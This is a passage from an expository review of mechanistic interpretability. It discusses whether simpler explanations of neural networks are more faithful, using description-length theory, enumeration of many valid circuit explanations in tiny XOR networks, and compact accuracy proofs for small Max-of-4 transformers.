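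The study's main results come from 24 versions of BERT and several collections of texts, and they show a tradeoff between simplicity and performance. On all four collections used in this test, the best classifier had more complex explanations than the worst, by 0.30 to 0.74 standard deviations. The pattern did not hold consistently for individual texts. On three of the four collections, simpler explanations tended to go with a higher probability for the label, but on the film reviews the average relation was the opposite.

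The second finding is that a model's output can have a simple explanation even when people find the text difficult to label. In 67 of 72 classifiers, explanations were not reliably more spread out for texts whose labels annotators disagreed about. In the other five, the relation was very weak, with correlations of no more than 0.12.

For the third finding, Sinha and colleagues compared the explanations with human rationales, the words that annotators had marked as their reasons for calling a post hateful or not. Simpler explanations tended to be closer to the rationales, with an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.70 depending on how the researchers combined the three annotators' markings. But simplicity also correlated with closeness to shuffled rationales, at 0.10 to 0.23, and to a uniform baseline, at 0.30, so some of the apparent agreement is unrelated to which words the annotators chose.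 The researchers state in a poster heading that simplicity tends to align with human rationales, but conclude in their abstract, *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, that simpler explanations need not align with them.

None of these tests measures faithfulness. Bhatt and colleagues define it through a separate test, which replaces some of the input's features with neutral values and checks whether the model's output changes in proportion to those features' importance scores. Sinha and colleagues assume that simpler explanations tend to be less accurate about a model's inner workings, and their experiments test other consequences of choosing them. A match with human rationales could even mislead. If a model classified posts as hateful because of their punctuation, an explanation that highlighted the insults would look right to annotators but be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation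 would highlight the punctuation and match no annotator's reasons.

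## What theory predicts about simplicity and faithfulness

The experiments on people show why someone might trust a simple explanation, but not whether they should, which theory can help answer. A short proof shows that allowing longer explanations never reduces faithfulness, provided that we always find the most faithful one. There are also arguments for preferring the shorter of two explanations, but they rest on assumptions that only partly hold for neural networks.

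### Why a larger size limit never hurts

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function $g$ that approximates the network's function $f$, and measures its size by Kolmogorov complexity. Let $\mathcal{I}_k$ be the set of all explanations of at most $k$ bits, and let $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ be the error of $g$. The lowest error that anyone can reach within $k$ bits is

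$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{I}_k}\mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

Any explanation that fits within 50 bits also fits within 200. Raising the limit from 50 to 200 therefore only adds candidates, so the lowest error among them can't rise. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks. It works for any measure of size and any measure of error, behavioural or mechanistic, as long as neither measure changes with the limit.

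The proof covers only the best explanation at each limit. Rao summarizes a companion result as "longer explanations are not less accurate than shorter ones", but a particular longer explanation can be less accurate than a shorter one. For the six-digit network from earlier, the 10-bit rule is right on all 64 inputs, while a 64-bit table of answers filled in at random would be right on only about half. Adding a false exception to the rule would also make it longer and less faithful.

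For the same reason, measured faithfulness can fall as size increases without contradicting the proof. Larger limits admit far more candidates, so a search may miss the best one. Researchers may also compare circuits of exactly five and exactly six components, instead of at most five and at most six. The sixth component might suppress the right answer unless a seventh counteracts it, and then every circuit of six could do worse than the best circuit of five.

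Rao also proves that an explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the network's function must differ from it somewhere. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity. An explanation that matches the network everywhere can still be shorter than the list of weights. The short rule would match the six-digit network on every input even if the network had a million weights. The result requires an error measure that counts every input. If the measure is an average over a distribution in which some inputs never occur, a simpler explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about those inputs.

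Few functions have short, exact explanations. There are $2^{64}$ yes-or-no functions of six binary digits but only 2,047 programs of at most 10 bits, so at most one function in nine quadrillion can be explained exactly by a program that short. We should expect to find short, faithful explanations only if training produces very unusual networks.

### Adding up the bits

The proof gives no reason to stop at any particular size. The minimum description length principle from earlier does, because it charges for length as well as for errors. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls its basic version a two-part code. For data $D$, choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

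$$L(H)+L(D\mid H),\qquad L(D\mid H)=-\log_2 P(D\mid H),$$

where the second term, the cost of corrections, is small when the hypothesis makes the data probable.

To apply this to yes-or-no behaviour, suppose that an explanation agrees with the network on a share $a$ of $n$ inputs. Recording where it goes wrong takes about $n\,h(a)$ bits, where

$$h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

is the binary entropy. This comes to 0.469 bits per input at 90% agreement, 0.141 at 98% and 0.011 at 99.9%.

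Suppose three explanations of the same network take 50, 200 and 900 bits to write and match it on 90%, 98% and 99.9% of inputs, respectively. The table gives the total number of bits for each, with the shortest in bold.

| Number of inputs | 50 bits, 90% agreement | 200 bits, 98% agreement | 900 bits, 99.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **97** | 214 | 901 |
| 1,000 | 519 | **341** | 911 |
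| 100,000 | 46,950 | 14,344 | **2,041** |

The ranking changes because we write the explanation once but correct its errors on every new batch of inputs. The 50-bit explanation has the shortest total up to about 458 inputs, and the 200-bit explanation has the shortest from there to about 5,380. At 100 inputs, though, the 50-bit explanation saves only 3 bits compared with listing the network's 100 answers.

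Grünwald describes the same pattern in curve fitting. If the true curve is an exponential and the candidates are polynomials, the method selects higher-degree polynomials as data accumulate. He concludes that preferring simple models is a good strategy for small samples, but denies that it means believing simple models are more likely to be true.

Interpretability researchers can usually run a network on 100,000 inputs as easily as on 100, and in the example the larger sample changes the preferred explanation from the shortest to the longest. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this dependence on sample size by setting a minimum level of faithfulness. With a minimum of 98%, they would choose the 200-bit explanation however many inputs they tested. But the choice then depends on the minimum, and no theorem determines what it should be.

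The two-part code is also shorter for uniform explanations, but only when the network has a pattern. If describing one attention head takes 100 bits, describing fifty heads separately takes 5,000, while one description that fits them all takes 100. If ten heads depart from the pattern, naming each takes about 6 bits and describing it takes another 100. Together with the shared description, that makes 1,160 bits, still far fewer than 5,000. If every head did something different, a uniform explanation would save nothing.

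### Flexible hypotheses and the Occam factor

Bayesian statistics gives another reason to favour simple hypotheses. Suppose we know only that the six-digit network either compares some pair of digits or stores an arbitrary table of answers. We consider the 15 possible pairs equally likely, and likewise all possible tables. We then test ten inputs, and the answers fit only one of the pairs. The probability of getting exactly those answers was 1/15 if the network compares a pair, and 1/1,024 if it stores a table. The results therefore favour the comparison by about 68 to 1.

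Some tables match all ten answers perfectly, but the table hypothesis still loses because it could have fitted any ten answers, and so gave little probability to the ones we saw. This automatic penalty for flexibility is called the Bayesian Occam factor. According to Grünwald, modern versions of the description-length method often give the same results as Bayesian comparisons like this one.

Models with the same number of parts can differ in flexibility. Grünwald cites a comparison of two psychological laws, Fechner's and Stevens's, that relate, for example, the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. Each has two adjustable numbers. When researchers fitted both laws to small samples of data generated from Fechner's law, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of trials. In the same way, an explanation of a network could have few components but be flexible if it left open what those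 components do.

The Occam factor compares families of hypotheses, so it can't distinguish between two specific explanations that both fit the data, such as a rule and the same rule with an exception for an untested input. Only their prior probabilities can distinguish them. The two-part code favours the shorter rule because it builds in a prior. Minimising $L(H)+L(D\mid H)$ is the same as maximising $2^{-L(H)}P(D\mid H)$, so each extra bit in $L(H)$ halves a hypothesis's prior probability. Using the result as evidence that the shorter explanation is true therefore assumes that shorter explanations are more probable.

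### Noise and sampling

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. They used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to make the statistical argument against overly flexible hypotheses precise for curves fitted to noisy measurements. Under certain conditions, the theorem lets us estimate how well a family of curves will predict by taking the log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) of its best-fitting member and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter raises this estimate only if it increases the log-likelihood by more than one. A simple curve can therefore predict better than a complicated one even when the truth is complicated.

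This argument applies only to noisy data, and a network's weights contain no noise in the relevant sense. A measurement that departs from a smooth curve may be an error that scientists should ignore, but a weight that departs from a neat pattern is part of the network and affects each run. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, not with the phenomenon the model predicts. If a network memorised a few wrongly labelled pictures in training, an explanation that leaves them out might describe the task better but be less faithful to the network.

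The risk of fitting a limited sample of inputs by luck remains, and a simple count shows how much length matters. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of at most $k$ bits. If an explanation is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it agrees with the network on $n$ inputs drawn at random is less than $0.99^n$. The chance that any such explanation passes is therefore less than

$$2^{k+1}\times 0.99^{n}.$$

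We need about 4,000 inputs to bring this below 1% for explanations of up to 50 bits, and about 62,600 for explanations of up to 900 bits.

I give this argument more weight than the one from noise because it applies even to a network that always gives the same answer to the same input. It shows only that a longer explanation deserves less trust than a shorter one that has passed the same tests, because more explanations of that length could have passed by luck. More testing can make up for this, and it usually takes little effort. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

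### The choice of language

These lengths depend on the language we write the explanations in. As Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. In the invented example, we could reserve the single digit 0 for the 900-bit explanation and put a 1 in front of every other description. The three explanations would then take 51, 201 and 1 bits, and we would choose the most detailed one for any number of inputs.

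By a well-known theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for two-part codes. Such codes can be set up in many ways, but those general enough to count as universal reach the same minimum up to an additive constant. The number of bits needed to correct errors grows with the number of inputs, so it eventually outweighs any constant. In the example, the 900-bit explanation wins at 100,000 inputs in both codes.

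But this helps only when the explanations differ in accuracy. If two explanations make the same number of errors, the error terms cancel and the choice of language can decide the result, however much data we collect. This is the case in which researchers want simplicity to break a tie.

In reply to the charge of arbitrariness, Grünwald says that we may not use just any code. The refined version of the method prescribes a code that gives each family of hypotheses a complexity that doesn't depend on how we write the hypotheses down. But he warns that, without additions, this works only for a finite number of families that meet certain mathematical conditions. Explanations of networks, which mix diagrams, labels and claims about components, rarely come in such families.

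Predicting the data in sequence is another way to avoid writing the hypothesis down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, apply this method to networks themselves. They train a network on the first batch of labels, count the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next batch, then train on both batches and continue. They define regret as the total minus the bits that the fully trained network needs for the same labels. In two standard image collections, regret had a correlation of at least 0.9 with how much worse networks did on new pictures than on their training pictures. The result suggests that compressibility, measured this way, is informative about networks' performance on new data, but it doesn't show which explanation of a network is right. Researchers could score explanations the same way, revising each one after every batch, but the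 score would then depend on how they revised them.

Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on its reader. They suggest a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If researchers find a short, sufficiently faithful explanation in this code, they have learned that the network contains such a structure. But if two explanations are equally faithful, the shorter is only the one researchers expected to be easier to read.

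### Two equally simple explanations

Two explanations can be equally simple even when people agree on the language for writing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives a single digit, 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the digit, and the network outputs 1 if either holds a 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either component would be enough to produce it.

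The four possible circuits contain neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. We test a circuit by setting every component outside it to 0. A alone reproduces every output, and so does B alone. The circuit with both components is equally accurate but larger, so minimality leaves A alone and B alone as candidates. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that treats the two components alike must give both candidates the same score. Scoring A higher because of its name would break the tie, but the choice would be arbitrary.

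Interventions on single components show that both one-component explanations are wrong. If the input is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. The explanation that only A matters fails in the same way when we force B to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result correctly, so in this case minimality had ruled out the right explanation.

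The paper distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit a network, and they call for different solutions. If the set of permitted explanations is too flexible, a preference for simplicity can help by narrowing it. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need to run more tests, which can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all. The tests to add are obvious in the toy network, but in a large network the redundant mechanisms may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Exhaustive tests on small networks have found many incompatible explanations that are both faithful and minimal, so the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

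### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "hard to vary" criterion might seem to avoid these difficulties, because it concerns whether an explanation's details matter, not its length. They illustrate it with explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. We could substitute another goddess or motive and predict the same winters. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and changing the details of that explanation changes what it predicts for each hemisphere.

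The score from earlier, $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$, is the two-part code length with the sign reversed, if we measure both terms in bits. But an explanation only has to be a local maximum of this score among explanations a few edits away, where an edit inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps symbols.

A local test is good at finding useless additions. In the invented example with 1,000 inputs, the 900-bit explanation is 700 bits longer than the 200-bit one but saves only about 130 bits of corrections. If the longer explanation is the shorter one plus a list of separate exceptions, at least one exception must take more bits to state than it saves, and deleting it would raise the score. But if the 900-bit explanation is a different account with no detachable parts, it can be a local maximum even though its total is worse. Several rival explanations can then all be hard to vary, and the criterion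 gives no way to choose among them.

The criterion also depends on the notation used to write explanations, which affects both the complexity $k$ and which explanations are a few edits apart. A change that takes one symbol in one notation might take a whole page in another.

The criterion also doesn't solve the problem of limited samples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a good explanation as one that would do worse on new data if we modified it, but their formula uses only the data researchers used to fit the explanation. Adding an exception for an untested input makes the explanation more complex without making it more accurate on that data, so the criterion rules out the exception even if the network does treat that input differently.

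For the network with two copying components, replacing "A" with "B" in the explanation is a single edit that leaves the score unchanged. If a local maximum has to score higher than all its neighbours, neither explanation is hard to vary, which is the correct result because the choice between them is arbitrary. If ties are allowed, both are hard to vary. On ordinary runs, the circuit with both components isn't hard to vary under either definition, because deleting one component makes it simpler without any loss of accuracy. Once the data include enough runs in which researchers force A or B to a chosen value, the circuit with both components becomes the only one of the four circuits that is hard to vary.

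## Tests on networks small enough to check completely

Theory does not settle how often a trained network has several equally good explanations. For a very small network, researchers can find out by listing the candidate explanations and testing each one. They can also use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, then measure how high that minimum is and how much computing the proof takes.

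### Listing the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output the XOR of its two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They then searched for explanations in the two ways common in the field. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps.

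They began by enumerating every possible circuit. To test each one, they deleted all the neurons and connections outside it and ran what remained on its own. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test data, and called these circuits perfect.

Next they tried to read each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. A logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They worked through the circuit one layer at a time, recording how active each neuron was for every combination of values from the neurons before it. They then tried every way of splitting that range of activity in two, with the upper part standing for 1 and the lower part for 0. Each split that cleanly separated the cases let them read the neuron as a particular gate. They followed up every split that worked, and abandoned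 a reading if none did. The perfect circuits had 535.8 readings each on average, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the search didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

For the other approach, they wrote down the 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep. To test a formula, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and ran interchange interventions, the swaps described earlier, on each assignment, or mapping. A mapping is perfect if the network and the formula agree after every swap. They counted only perfect mappings that no larger one contains, and called these minimal. In this first network they tested only two of the formulas. Both had perfect minimal mappings, 159 in total.

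That makes 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and Méloux and colleagues say most of them are incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if they answer the same question in the same style but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### How much the explanations disagree

The totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues also analyzed a second XOR network of the same shape and printed some of the explanations in full. This network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. One of those circuits has 24 readings. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. In the other half, it computes NOR, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0.

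Both readings fit because the neuron has three levels of activity. It is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A threshold at −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, and a threshold at 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. Describing the neuron as encoding the number of inputs that are 1 would cover both readings, but the search allowed only two values per neuron. Some of the surplus explanations therefore result from this limit on how explanations could be written.

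A preference for short formulas rules out some of the other readings. One reading of this circuit contains the clause "NAND or NOR", which can be shortened to the equivalent "NAND". But both first-layer neurons in the circuit have the same three levels, and the 24 readings form 12 mirror-image pairs in which the two neurons swap roles. The readings in each pair are equally long, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, as with the two copying components in the previous section.

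Interventions narrowed the possible explanations further. Only four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings in this network, with 12 mappings in all. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in where the negations are placed. Ignoring that difference leaves six distinct mappings, all of which put AND, or its negation, in the same neuron. The 24 readings of the circuit allow NAND to be in either of two neurons, so the interventions count against at least half of them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about two other neurons, either of which can represent OR. The shorter pair of formulas needs only one of these neurons, and formula length gives no reason to choose one over the other.

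### What raises and lowers the number of explanations

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among the networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in the smallest to 910,000 in the largest. The median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

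The larger networks had too many circuits to list, so the search covered only those with a sparsity above 0.3, meaning circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. This was the lowest cut-off that kept the search manageable. The circuit counts are therefore lower bounds. The counts of readings fall even further short, because the number of readings grows exponentially with a circuit's size and the search skipped the biggest circuits. The cut-off also mildly favors simpler circuits, but hundreds of thousands of readings remained.

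Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once, each with its own output. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, with no significant change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, have fewer redundant explanations per task than a network that learned only XOR. But language models are also far larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations.

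Better training did little to narrow down the possible explanations. Networks trained to a very low error had slightly fewer valid algorithms, but no fewer mappings for each algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Several explanations could fit even an untrained network whose random weights happened to compute a gate. A perfect score on these tests is therefore no evidence that training produced the mechanism an explanation describes.

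For a somewhat more realistic case, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. It passes 784 pixel values through two layers of 128 neurons, then through a few layers of three neurons. In the narrow final part alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduce the network's output. Each can be joined to any valid circuit for the first part, so if the first part has a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so the example is weaker than it may seem.

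### Whether simplicity narrows the field

Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can choose among thousands of perfect circuits by picking the sparsest. They state that in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival.

The printed examples support the claim for one network, where the mirror-image readings tie exactly. The paper gives little evidence for the other networks. It doesn't report how many circuits tie for sparsest in each network, or how many readings use the fewest gates. A preference for short formulas could quite possibly cut 45,543 readings to a few dozen, which would be useful even though more than one reading would remain.

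We also can't learn from the experiment whether the simplest explanation is the most faithful. Every explanation on the list scores perfectly on its own test, so there are no differences in faithfulness for simplicity to predict. Researchers would need a test that some of the explanations fail. The circuit test is particularly lenient, because a part that can do the job alone passes even if the intact network doesn't rely on it.

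Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and researchers could leave out a component only if they showed that it has no causal effect. Méloux and colleagues also favour checking each explanation with several kinds of test.

### Whether one explanation is needed

A pragmatist could reply that an explanation has served its purpose if it predicts what the network will do and lets engineers control it, even if another explanation does the same. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and illustrate it with a dispute over a method for locating algorithms in networks. Critics had pointed out that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, in part, that the explanation still predicts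 the network's behaviour and allows people to manipulate it.

They also compare the situation to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. This comparison makes rival explanations of a network seem more equivalent than they are, because two explanations that put the same gate in different neurons predict different results when someone alters one of those neurons.

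For the same reason, the pragmatic reply works only if people use each explanation for purposes covered by the tests it has passed. Suppose a network contains two circuits that are each sufficient for some harmful behaviour. An explanation that names only the first predicts the outputs perfectly, but if an engineer deletes that circuit to remove the behaviour, the second will still produce it.

Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may not have this problem, but they add that anyone who believes they don't has to show why it would disappear at scale.

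### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Researchers can use compact proofs to judge an explanation by how high an accuracy it helps them prove and how much computation the proof requires. Gross and colleagues tried this on a task they call Max-of-4, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with only one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible inputs was 0.9992.

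The explanation is short. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues worked this out by studying one network and then confirmed it with measurements on all 151. The explanation is therefore also uniform, although it covers only networks with the same design and training recipe.

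The theorem to prove has the form

$$\bar s=\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(l,M(t))\big]\ \ge\ b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ the right answer, $M(t)$ the network's output, and $f$ equals 1 if the output is right and 0 if it isn't. The average $\bar s$ is thus the network's true accuracy, and $b$ is the guaranteed minimum. The proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and calculates $b$. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design, the number $C$ calculates is never higher than the true accuracy. Because the argument covers every such network, researchers write it once and only have to rerun the program for each new set of weights.

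The explanation is used to reduce the compute needed to run $C$. If we know that order hardly matters, for instance, we can handle all the orderings of four numbers together instead of one at a time. But order can still matter a little, and a guarantee has to hold even where the explanation is slightly wrong. Gross and colleagues therefore set whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt the network most, which they call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablations can't support a guarantee because they test only typical cases, and the omitted part might do harm on inputs that nobody tried.

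Suppose that, for some group of inputs, copying gives the right answer a lead of at least 5 points over every other answer. The direct path adds between −1 and 1 point to each answer, but we don't work out how much for each input. At worst, it lowers the right answer by 1 point and raises another answer by 1. That leaves a lead of 3, so the network must be right on the whole group. If the direct path could add anything between −3 and 3 points, the right answer could end up 1 point behind. We would then have to count the whole group as wrong, even if the network gets every input in it right.

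### Proof length as a measure of simplicity

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run $C$. They ignore the written argument because it is so much shorter than the list of weights. Proofs range from showing that the accuracy is at least 0, which takes no computation, to running the network on every input.

Parsimony and description length, introduced earlier, measure the explanation itself, while proof length measures the checking that remains once we have the explanation. A more detailed explanation can mean a shorter proof. The shortest informative proofs require the most detailed explanation, and running every input requires none. As further support, Gross and colleagues counted the values in each proof that were looked up in the network without being explained. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer of them.

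Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, and that it assesses accuracy and simplicity together. The theorem itself covers only how often the network is right. It bears on the mechanism indirectly, because researchers can guarantee high accuracy with a calculation that takes little compute only if their simplified version of the weights stays close to the real ones.

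### From brute force to shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on the 151 networks. One is brute force, one is a "cubic" proof, and the other 100 are "sub-cubic" variants that combine a few tricks in different ways. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the number of operations grows with the range of input numbers.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

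The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different values, which are the largest number, the last number and one other. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on the relevant three-value inputs, it is also right on the mixtures. This leaves at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of values, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531.

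The sub-cubic proofs take too few steps to check every combination of three values. They treat all numbers sufficiently far below the largest as one group and assume the worst member of the group each time. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the required gap was usually between 1 and 5. If another number is closer than that to the largest, the proof counts the answer as wrong, which happens for about 6.9% of inputs in that network. The main version takes about $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

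| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

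Every row is for the same network, which has an accuracy of about 0.9992. A guarantee of 0.702 means that the researchers couldn't prove that the network succeeds on the other 30% of inputs, not that it fails on them.

### Shorter proofs and more faithful explanations

Across all the strategies, shorter proofs gave looser guarantees, because each step down the table replaces an exact calculation with an approximation and a worst-case allowance for its errors.

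Among proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Many of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores, which has an entry for each pair of numbers, with a single pattern that depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number. Gross and colleagues measured how well this pattern fits each network by dividing its strength by that of the next strongest pattern. The ratio averaged 620, with a standard deviation of 130. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have higher guarantees under the same proof strategy. This tests mechanistic faithfulness because the ratio describes the network's internal scores rather than its answers.

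The relation is modest. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. On the fitted line, a ratio one standard deviation above average corresponds to a guaranteed share of the true accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than a ratio one standard deviation below. In the same test on networks that take 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation. Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. These tests also compare how well one explanation fits different networks, whereas a researcher choosing between explanations has one network and several explanations.

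The averaging trick comes closer to that situation. Suppose one part of a network adds 4 points to the right answer's lead when the last number is large and nothing when it is small, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 4, but adding the worst cases of the two parts gives 0, which proves nothing. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on the last number, we can add its average for each last number to the first part before taking the worst case, and recover nearly all of the 4 points. Using this extra fact about how the parts vary doubled the guarantee for the same Max-of-4 networks from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

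The two findings produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Within a class of proofs, more faithful understanding goes with tighter guarantees. When the classes are combined, the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest guarantees, because they are also the shortest. Someone who looked only at the combined results might conclude that understanding a network makes it harder to prove tight guarantees about it.

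### How small errors compound

The steepest losses come from parts of the network that seem to contain no pattern. Suppose that 100 unexplained components each shift an output up or down by 0.1. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the shifts never line up. Now suppose that 100 components in the next layer each pass on a tenth of such a total. If the directions are again unrelated, the result is still typically about 1, but the worst case has grown tenfold to 100.

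Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four tables of weights. They removed the main patterns from each table and asked how far the remainder could shift the scores of two numbers relative to each other. Their conference slides list four answers for the same remainder. For comparison, the scores of neighbouring numbers such as 40 and 41 differ by about 7.

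| Method | Largest possible shift | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the tables and look | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them and double the largest entry | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply only some of them | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply none of them | 97 | 14 |

Multiplying the tables shows that the true shift is too small to make the head prefer a smaller number over the largest one, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that multiplication. Without it, the researchers can't rule out a shift of 97, which would be enough to make the head prefer a number 13 below the largest. This kind of shortcut lowers the guarantee from 0.675 to 0.316 in the earlier table. A cruder standard method gave a limit of 2,732, which is too large to rule anything out.

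Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable account of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, a low guarantee has two possible causes. The explanation may be missing real structure, or it may be essentially complete while the rest is noise that no short proof can show to be harmless. They lean towards the first when they treat poor guarantees as signs of gaps in understanding. But when they set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy changed only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. An ordinary ablation test would count that part as irrelevant, yet a proof still has to allow for its worst-case effect. A loose guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight one is good evidence for it.

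### Attempts to extend the method

The method scales well to more inputs. Gross and colleagues applied the cubic proof to networks that pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and it guaranteed accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which is $2^{70}$ times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. These networks still have only one layer, and they lack the blocks of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model.

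*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes those blocks in a network that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division. It treats the neurons as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The network's weights set the width and height of each rectangle. The paper aims to bound what the block does using only its weights, without running it on each input. For $n$ inputs, the direct check takes a number of operations proportional to $n$ times the number of weights, which the proposed check would reduce to a number proportional to $n$ plus the number of weights. Other researchers have written proofs for networks trained on more general group operations.

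According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write each proof by hand. The paper proposes deriving the proof from a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features are shared by several layers. This makes crosscoders better suited to compact proofs, because a proof has to follow a computation from layer to layer. The earlier proofs it describes all concern small networks trained on tasks such as finding a maximum or adding. In their slides, Gross and colleagues list further open problems, including automating both the interpretation and the proof, and stopping the allowance for errors from growing exponentially with the number of layers. For the growing errors, they suggest retraining the network slightly, estimating the errors by sampling, or accepting heuristic arguments in place of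 strict proof. The last two would give up the worst-case guarantee.

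## Competing explanations of networks trained on arithmetic and group operations

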